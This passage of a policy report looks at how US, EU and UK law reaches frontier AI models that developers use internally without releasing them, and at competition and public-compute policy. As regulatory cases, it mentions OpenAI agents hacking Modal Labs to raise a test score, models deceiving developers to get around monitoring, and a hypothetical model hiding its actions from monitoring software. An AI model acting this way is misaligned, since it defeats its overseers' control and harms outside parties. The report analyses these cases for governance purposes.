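The government's choice of problem also determined which powers it considered. Its reply listed the CMA's powers to stop anti-competitive agreements and abuses of a dominant position, block some mergers, protect consumers, and investigate whole markets. These powers all concern markets, so they would hardly reach a developer that used a powerful model only for its own research.

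In February 2024 another Lords committee took up the subject in relation to large language models. Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reports the committee's warning that a few companies could "rapidly consolidate control of a critical market and stifle new players". By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, after using it internally for months.

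## What must developers now disclose about models they keep for themselves?

The politicians of 2016 to 2018 relied mostly on companies to volunteer what they knew. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that deal with a developer's internal use of its models, and the European Union has a law that may cover it. The three American laws mainly require a developer to write a confidential summary of its own risk assessments and send it to a state office. None of them makes a developer tell the public that an unreleased model exists or how capable it is.

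### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before.

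A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the controls on it.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the office. The public has no right to see them, and only officials with a specific need may read them.

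SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model, including a summary of its risk assessments, only when it deploys the model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, but not if the main purpose is evaluation. A company could therefore let its staff and a few outside testers use a model for years without publishing anything about it.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition covers much of what people fear from a system that escapes its makers, but it mostly leaves out the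 other danger of secrecy, that a company's leaders could use an obedient model to gain power over the state.

The revenue test leaves another gap. A company with rich investors but no customers would not have to send the state any summaries, even if its model were far better than anyone else's. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to, because the law provides fines only for large developers.

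### Which incidents count?

A frontier developer in California has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
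- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The first three headings require harm. If spies copied the weights of an unreleased model, the company would not have to report it under the first heading until somebody was hurt. The OpenAI agents that probed government websites in 2026 caused no known injury, so they would not qualify either. The fourth heading suits internal models best, and the behaviour it describes resembles what employees of Anthropic and OpenAI described to Axios. But the company is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

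The bill was once stricter. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, took internal-use assessments out of public disclosure, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which supported the bill, spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine, and the lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the money.

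SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives the published frameworks some weight. The ban would be less effective against a defensible but incomplete statement, such as the one Anthropic made in August 2026 about how much AI had sped up its work.

Employees may be the best source of information about a model that its developer doesn't release. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

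### New York adds a register and Illinois adds auditors

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

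The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions and most of its duties. It gives the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, a somewhat stronger position:

- A large developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the registration at least every two years.
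- It needs the office's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months.
- It must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
- The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- The office can create further reporting duties by regulation.

The power to make regulations could be the most useful of these. The register lists companies, not models, but the office might use this power to require each company to list its internal models and their test results, without the need for a new law.

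The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that a company built and used entirely in California. New York also lacks California's whistleblower protections.

The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It has since opened registration, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Because the office began hiring three months before the law takes effect, it will at first struggle to judge whether a frontier developer's summary is sound.

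Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of their internal-use assessments and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois alone requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028.

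The developer hires the auditor but must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini. This partly solves the problem that METR's readers had with Anthropic's cuts, since someone outside the company could see what was missing. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

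The states could also pool what they learn, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York is the natural place to start because its act lets the office pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's equivalent provision mentions incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not the summaries.

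### Does the EU AI Act apply to internal deployment?

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules for them cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

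Lawyers disagree about whether any of this covers a model that its maker only uses internally. Pistillo calls it an open question.

The act may cover models that developers keep for themselves, because it applies to "putting into service" an AI system, which it defines to include supplying one "for own use" in the EU. That seems to describe a company whose European staff use its own AI. But the act distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it, and it applies to providers of general-purpose models when they place them "on the market". Kwon and Casper answer this with recital 97, a passage in the act's preamble that treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that connects a model to its files and software tools so that staff can use it has probably built such a system.

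Opponents can point to two exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and a developer could argue that this covers a model that helps design its successor. Kwon and Casper answer that the first exemption ends when staff start relying on the system for real work, and that speeding up the development of a commercial product isn't purely scientific.

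Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The argument for covering frontier models therefore seems stronger than the argument against where European staff use them, though it depends heavily on a recital, which can help a court interpret the law but can't create a duty by itself. The argument is weaker for a model that only staff in San Francisco use, although the act can also apply when someone uses an AI system's output in the EU, which might bring some of those models within its scope.

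Even if that argument succeeds, officials might not learn much. Companies that sign the code must write a general safety framework and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. They must submit the detailed Model Report, which includes test results and describes what the model can do, only when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators would not get this report for a purely internal model. That is hard to reconcile with their use of recital 97, because if an internal model counts as being on the market, the company should have to submit the report too.

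### A federal bill with greater access

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The bill has not passed and will lapse if it doesn't before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

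The bill's weak point is enforcement. It would prohibit a developer from deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a ban on release doesn't deter a company that has no plans to release the model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
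| Status, December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, but disputed for internal models | Not passed |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main information on internal use | Risk summaries | Risk summaries | Safety framework | Code, data and weights, on request |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office | Department of Energy |
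| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No equivalent among the duties described above |
| Main sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Ban on release |

### Six months inside one company

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws: their scope is unclear, assessments don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators cannot find out which systems exist. A hypothetical model illustrates these gaps.

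Suppose a large developer's staff in San Francisco and New York use a model from January to June 2027, and the company never releases it. In February the company lets the model start training runs and begins retraining it every day on the company's own code. In April engineers discover that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring software, though nobody is hurt. In June the company replaces it with a successor that the model helped design.

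The problem of scope arises in January. Both California and New York require the company to explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results, so managers could call the first months a trial. However, the duty to send summaries doesn't depend on this word, because it covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The ambiguity therefore has more effect on how carefully the company reviews the model before relying on it than on whether officials hear about the risk.

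By the end of March, when the first summary is due, the company may have retrained the model 59 times. The summary could still describe an assessment from January, because neither state specifies which changes require a new assessment. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed substantially, but the company writes that test and could find each day's change too small to count as substantial.

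The EU code deals with this better. Signatories must update their Model Reports when a model's capabilities change materially, and the code lists access to additional tools as an example of such a change. Permission to start training runs might well qualify. But the provider decides whether it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change has undermined its safety case, and it may not have to produce a Model Report for an internal model at all.

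In April, the company must decide whether the model's deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If it decides that it does, it must tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days. If not, officials may learn of the deception only from the next summary or from a whistleblower. They cannot check the decision against the company's records unless they already have a reason to ask for them.

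By the time the company retires the model in June, each state has probably received two summaries, but the public has received nothing about the model. California's yearly report on incidents might include the deception, but only in anonymous, combined figures.

The EU would probably have no jurisdiction over this model unless someone in the EU used its output. If the company's Dublin office had used it too, the company and the Commission could have disputed recital 97 for the whole six months. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could have demanded the weights in February, but only if it had known the model existed.

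Kwon and Casper describe this last problem as circular, since officials need information to establish their authority and need authority to get the information. The problem is less severe for the leading companies, whose names and data centres are public, than for a developer that nobody has noticed. A department with the bill's powers could ask each leading company every month for details of every model above the threshold. A company could still lie, but lying in answer to a direct question is riskier than staying silent.

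### Could better rules close the gaps?

Kwon and Casper discuss several possible fixes without choosing among them. A law could apply when staff depend on a model for important work, when the model has access to sensitive systems, or when it runs with fewer safeguards than the public version. Such a law would target the risk well but rely on the company's description of what its staff do. The duties could instead start once a company has used a fixed amount of computing power to run the model. Officials could check that more easily, but a harmless model might exceed the limit while a dangerous one stayed below it.

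Companies could also keep records that inspectors can examine at any time, or submit the test data behind their summaries. For enforcement, Kwon and Casper mention fines that grow with revenue and a ban on releasing other products until the company complies. Such a ban would affect a company that keeps one model secret if it sells others.

Stricter rules have drawbacks. Researchers try new versions constantly, and a law that treated every trial as a deployment would overwhelm both them and the regulator with reports. The regulator would also need secure facilities and expert staff to handle detailed files on unreleased models, though Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and medicines regulation offer precedents.

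The current laws are a reasonable start if the main aim is to make companies assess internal risks and vouch for the results, but they are a poor way to find out whether the assessments are right. METR needed inside access to spot the shortcomings in Anthropic's account, and neither California nor New York requires a company to give anyone such access.

### The "morally binding" commitment

The document that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 does provide for outside checks. Its title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it carries the signatures of leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers":

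1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in relation to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the reports.

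This goes further than California's and New York's laws in two ways. It covers training, so a company can't put off the controls until it decides to release a model, and it includes an outside auditor.

However, the company chooses the auditor, and the reports do not have to go beyond its board. An auditor that wanted to publish its own conclusions, as METR did, would have to negotiate that right with the company.

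Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump said that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with wrongdoers. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also suggested about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". Görgen notes that this committee had no defined members, powers or timetable.

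Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the commitment balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues write that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitment a start, and according to the document, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

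The promises may have some indirect legal force. A company that publicly claimed to follow the commitment while ignoring it could be violating SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Ordinary law also applies to harm from unreleased models, so victims of hacking by such a model can sue. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach under the state's computer-fraud law. But victims can sue only after someone discovers the harm.

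### Can Washington override the states?

No federal statute has displaced these state laws. Congress has tried to override state AI rules before, but Duball wrote at the end of September 2026 that it was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal AI safety legislation. New York's preparations in November suggest that its officials expect to enforce their act.

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to take control of AI regulation away from the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot override a state statute, so the administration would need a court or Congress to do so.

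SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter more as companies work with intelligence agencies on unreleased models. If a contract required secrecy about such a model, the company might be able to withhold information about it from California.

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 instructed a group led by the NSA to develop a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Participation is voluntary. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

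If a company used a model for six months and then released it, government testers might see it only in the last month. A model the company never meant to release would have no release date to count back from.

### What has become compulsory since 2016?

In 2016 the NSTC, the White House's science policy council, recommended that industry keep the government informed of general progress in AI. No American law requires this. California now requires reports on the risks of internal use, and New York will from January, but a company can comply without telling officials how quickly its models are improving or which milestone they are about to reach.

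Incident reporting has changed more. The NSTC discussed it for aircraft and cars, and all three states now require AI developers to report incidents to named recipients by set deadlines. The European Parliament asked in 2017 that engineers disclose dangers, and California now legally protects some employees who do so, though it does not require them to.

Hibbard proposed that the public should know the purpose and workings of every advanced system. This proposal has made the least progress, since even the new reports on internal use are confidential. At the federal level, disclosure about internal models is still voluntary, as it was in 2016, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation that would require it.

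## What have competition policy and public investment done about concentration?

Governments had two ways to deal with powerful companies long before they wrote laws about frontier models. Competition authorities can block mergers and stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals, and governments can pay for things the market does not supply, such as computers for scientists. American and British competition authorities have learned a lot about how frontier AI is funded but have ordered few changes.

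### What the cloud companies got for their money

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so competition authorities have looked closely at the cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships, in which Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic.

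The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) drew on the companies' internal documents as well as public reports. The reported investments were $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

The contracts required the developers to spend a large part of this money on their investor's cloud services, an arrangement FTC staff called "circular spending". Amazon initially invested $4 billion in Anthropic, for example, and a 2023 contract reportedly committed Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. This reduced the amount Amazon could lose, and Anthropic got scarce chips but became less free to buy them elsewhere.

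The partnerships also gave the investors, to varying degrees, access to intellectual property connected with the developers' most advanced models and to data on the models' performance and revenue. The FTC staff worried that a cloud company could use this information to build competing products. With this access, a cloud company may also know more about a developer's unreleased work than any government does.

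In late 2023, some smaller developers waited months to rent chips, and one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. The staff did not know whether this had improved. They listed three things to watch: whether the partnerships would deprive other developers of chips and engineers, tie developers to one cloud, or expose sensitive information. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

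The FTC could compel the companies to hand over documents, which METR could not do at Anthropic. But the public version of the FTC's report has gaps too, because the agency had to protect trade secrets.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the facts but objected to the list of things to watch. He thought a quick study of five companies could not support predictions about a whole industry. The criticism is fair, and the staff themselves wrote that judging the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work.

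Ferguson became the FTC's chairman days later and kept investigating Microsoft. By February 2026 the agency had demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It asked whether Microsoft made its software harder to use on other clouds, and how Microsoft bundled AI with products such as Office. An earlier demand reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a possible competitor. The FTC had made no final decision.

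*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, one day after technology leaders signed the White House commitment. Because it concerns harm to consumers, the investigation is likely to focus on products that people use, not on models that stay inside the company.

### Why the UK could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

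Britain's competition authority, the CMA, first had to establish that it had the power to act. In *AI Foundation Models* (2024), it counted more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It feared that these companies would restrict access to chips, data and expertise, steer customers towards their own AI, or use partnerships to neutralise future competitors. It also suspected that some companies had designed their deals to avoid merger rules.

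The CMA can review a deal when one company gains influence over another's policy, or moves from influence to control. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him four days later. Microsoft may have played an important role in his return, so the CMA opened an investigation that December into whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI.

Fifteen months later the CMA decided that Microsoft had not. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* explains that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 and still had "a high level of material influence". But OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being the exclusive supplier of all OpenAI's computing power, which allowed OpenAI to pursue a $100 billion data centre project with other partners.

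The CMA had no jurisdiction because Microsoft had not moved from influence over OpenAI to control, so it never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. Its head of mergers warned against reading the decision as a "clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. Critics linked the outcome to changes in the CMA's political environment.

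The merger test depends on whether control has changed, regardless of how much more important the influenced company has become. Microsoft, for example, first gained influence over OpenAI before ChatGPT existed.

Competition authorities may also be unable to review a deal if a company's sales are too small. In September 2024 the CMA found that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, already one of the world's leading AI developers, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too low.

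### From cloud computing to office software

The CMA had more power over cloud computing, which it could investigate without a merger. Its inquiry began in October 2023, and in July 2025 the resulting *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services. That status would let the CMA impose legal duties on each company.

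The CMA's board chose not to do this for now. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls the March 2026 announcement a surprise. The CMA said that Amazon and Microsoft were taking steps to make their clouds work better with others and to address "egress fees", which customers pay to move their data out. These commitments are not binding (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

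The board instead chose to investigate Microsoft's business software. The investigation began on 14 May and can last nine months, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business?* (2026), so the CMA must decide by mid-February 2027. In its October *Proposed decision* (2026), the CMA favoured giving Microsoft the special status. The CMA may later look at AI features, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Designation alone would not change what Microsoft can do, because the CMA would still have to write the duties.

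If the regulator designates Microsoft in February, it will do so about three years and four months after the cloud inquiry began. In April 2024, six months into that inquiry, people still widely regarded GPT-4 as a leading model.

The European Union has also focused on access to customers and cloud services. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the special duties that the Digital Markets Act places on "gatekeeper" platforms. Neither service met the act's usual size thresholds, but the Commission thought both might still be important gateways between businesses and their customers. In December it opened a separate case about whether Meta was unfairly keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. These inquiries could make it easier for smaller AI companies to reach customers or change suppliers,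 but none of them concerns the capability of unreleased models.

### How much computing power can governments provide?

Public investment addresses the cost of entry directly. The best-known American programme is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that amount on computing and infrastructure about every 24 days.

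The US National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024. By late 2025, hundreds of research teams had used it, and the foundation had begun looking for an organisation to run a long-term version. Contributions from Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made the pilot larger but left it partly dependent on the industry whose advantage it was supposed to reduce.

Europe has bought more of its own supercomputers. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the same generation as the H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s that December, more than 70 times as many. Climate scientists and other researchers also use JUPITER for work unrelated to language models. By December 2025, the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres where start-ups and scientists can get computing time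 and advice.

The European Commission also proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to help private partners build them. These would be much closer in size to the leading developers' data centres. If each new chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, five gigafactories would match 1.25 million H100s, slightly more than Anthropic used in December 2025. But many organisations would share the five sites, and Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling each year.

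*Our AI* (2024), by France's advisory Artificial Intelligence Commission, recommended public investment of €5 billion a year for five years for training, research, computing and other aims. It supported public supercomputers but warned that they "will not be enough". It therefore proposed a joint European order for private computing power, public guarantees that new data centres would have customers, and a tax credit for companies that rented computing power in France.

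Another of its proposals would have everyone who invests in computing power, including the leading developers, offer 1% of it to developing countries. For the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates, 1% of the computing power they used in December 2025 is about 61,000 H100 equivalents, or two and a half times the capacity of the JUPITER supercomputer. The proposal would cost taxpayers little, but the commission's summary does not explain how to make companies in other countries take part.

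Public computers are already useful for research on open-weight models, but a university can't study a model whose developer refuses access, however many chips it has.

Spending on AI can also distract a government from oversight. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that officials who see AI mainly as a source of growth put expansion and control ahead of "structural accountability". But a government can make public investment accountable by attaching conditions. For example, a state that guarantees a data centre's income could require developers who use the centre to admit inspectors.

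### How international documents now describe the problem

International documents at first treated concentration mainly as a matter of who would benefit. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body warned in *Governing AI for Humanity* that the gains might go to a handful of states, companies and individuals. That year the French Artificial Intelligence Commission listed the concentration of technology "in the hands of a small number of countries, companies or individuals" as a systemic risk. The commission dismissed fears that existing AI would end humanity, so its concern about concentrated power evidently did not depend on them.

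The first full *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, also warned that if many hospitals, banks and ministries rely on a few models, one fault could disrupt all of them at once. The CMA made a similar point about resilience in 2024. Having more suppliers would help if their models did not share the same flaw.

The 2026 documents pay more attention to what governments can find out about AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers know little about the models companies use internally. The United Nations scientific panel warns of regulatory capture and governments' dependence on test data that developers choose to share. These problems would remain even if AI became cheap and every country had access to it.

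Neither document imposes a duty on developers, but the change in wording matters. Reading about missing information gives a government a reason to ask for inspection, whereas a government that reads only about unequal benefits will probably think first of subsidies.

### Could a crash make the largest firms larger?

Today's competition partly depends on investors who are willing to lose money. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (the US telecoms regulator) under President Obama, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

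Ownership of American railways became much more concentrated after a financial panic in 1873. Within about three decades, seven groups of financiers controlled two-thirds of the track, according to *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). The banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate was among those that reorganised bankrupt lines.

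Something similar could happen in AI under the partnership contracts. Suppose investors stop funding an independent developer that has promised to spend billions of dollars on one company's cloud. The cloud company is owed the money, already holds shares in the developer, and knows its finances and technology, so it would be an obvious buyer. The FTC found internal documents in which some of the companies recognised that a cloud company might buy its AI partner.

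A buyer might not need to buy the whole company. In 2024 the founders of three AI start-ups, Inflection, Character.ai and Adept, took senior jobs at Microsoft, Google and Amazon respectively, in deals that left the start-ups in existence. The CMA reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it, so authorities can sometimes review such deals. In a crash, however, a buyer can argue that the weaker company would otherwise close, and this argument carries some weight under competition law.

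The comparison with railways has limits. AI customers can send requests to a different model the same day, whereas a town with one railway line cannot easily get another. A crash could also make second-hand chips cheap enough for newcomers. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models might survive a crash as "stranded assets" that others could build on, just as a bankrupt railway's track remained in the ground. These models would keep a basic level of AI widely available but would soon fall behind if nobody paid to train better ones.

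Opponents of early intervention can point to the OECD's figures, which show falling prices and many more developers. Ferguson argued in 2025 that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the big technology companies, and that hasty regulation could strangle it or drive it to hostile countries. A rule that made it very difficult for cloud companies to invest could indeed have left OpenAI and Anthropic without the money and chips they needed to rival Google.

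But prices and numbers of suppliers give little evidence of what would happen if funding stopped. On Wheeler's argument, regulators must act before a crash, when prices are still falling and the evidence of harm is weakest. However, Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets, and the British cloud inquiry supports this view.

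Authorities have options between breaking companies up and doing nothing. They could require cloud companies to report every large investment in a frontier developer, and prepare now to look for other buyers if a developer fails. These steps would not change existing partnerships, and they would be of little use if only the largest technology companies could afford to buy a frontier developer in a crash.

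### A competitive market can still hide its best models

Suppose competition policy succeeds completely. Ten equally good developers sell AI at low prices, and customers can switch between them in a day. Each developer also has an unreleased model six months ahead of the one it sells. Customers are well protected against high prices, but nobody outside these companies has examined the world's ten most capable models.

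More competition could reduce that secrecy or increase it. A company that holds back a good model may lose customers to a competitor that releases one, so competition shortens some delays. But each company also has more competitors to hide its methods from, and the White House warned in 2016 that competition might make laboratories more secretive.

The authorities know that their view is partial. The CMA reported in 2024 that developers had released over 120 foundation models in about six months, bringing the known total to more than 330. It noted in a footnote that the count includes only models in the public domain and that "there may be others that are private". It also said that its principles cover only competition and consumers, and left safety to other parts of government.

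Competition policy can still reduce governance risk indirectly. A supplier has less power to pressure a government that can buy from others, and a regulator can learn something about one developer's hidden model by testing a rival's public one. Both benefits depend on having several developers at the frontier, and having several hundred cheap models is not enough.

The FTC could also use section 6(b) of its founding act to learn about unreleased models. The section lets it order companies to file annual or special reports answering specific questions about their business and practices. The FTC used this power to study the partnerships, and it could plausibly order each frontier developer to list the models its staff use and the date each came into use. The public would probably see only a summary, and companies might challenge the order in court. The partnership study took a year from the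 first orders to publication, so the FTC would have to complete a similar study of internal models much faster to describe models still in use.

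## Would the 2026 proposals for slowing and inspecting the leaders reduce the risk or entrench them?

The FTC could order frontier developers to list their unreleased models, but it couldn't make them test those models or slow down. In the second half of 2026, employees and executives of the leading companies asked governments for rules that would require testing or a slowdown. Critics suspect such rules would also protect these companies from competitors.

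### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, staff at frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and employees of smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

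A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents also hacked another company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Like the teams in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the laboratories might all be better off slowing down together, but one that slowed down alone would lose ground.

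The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

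A company could therefore support the letter and speed up its research the next day. The letter could still be useful, because a government can't enforce a limit on the pace of development without a way to measure it, and creating one would take time. But the letter concerns only pace. Unless the tools included inspections, outsiders would learn nothing new about unreleased models, and the letter did not ask companies to share those models.

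### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's proposals became stricter over the year. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June he wanted governments to be able to block or reverse the deployment of dangerous models. That power would not have stopped a company from using such a model in its own research.

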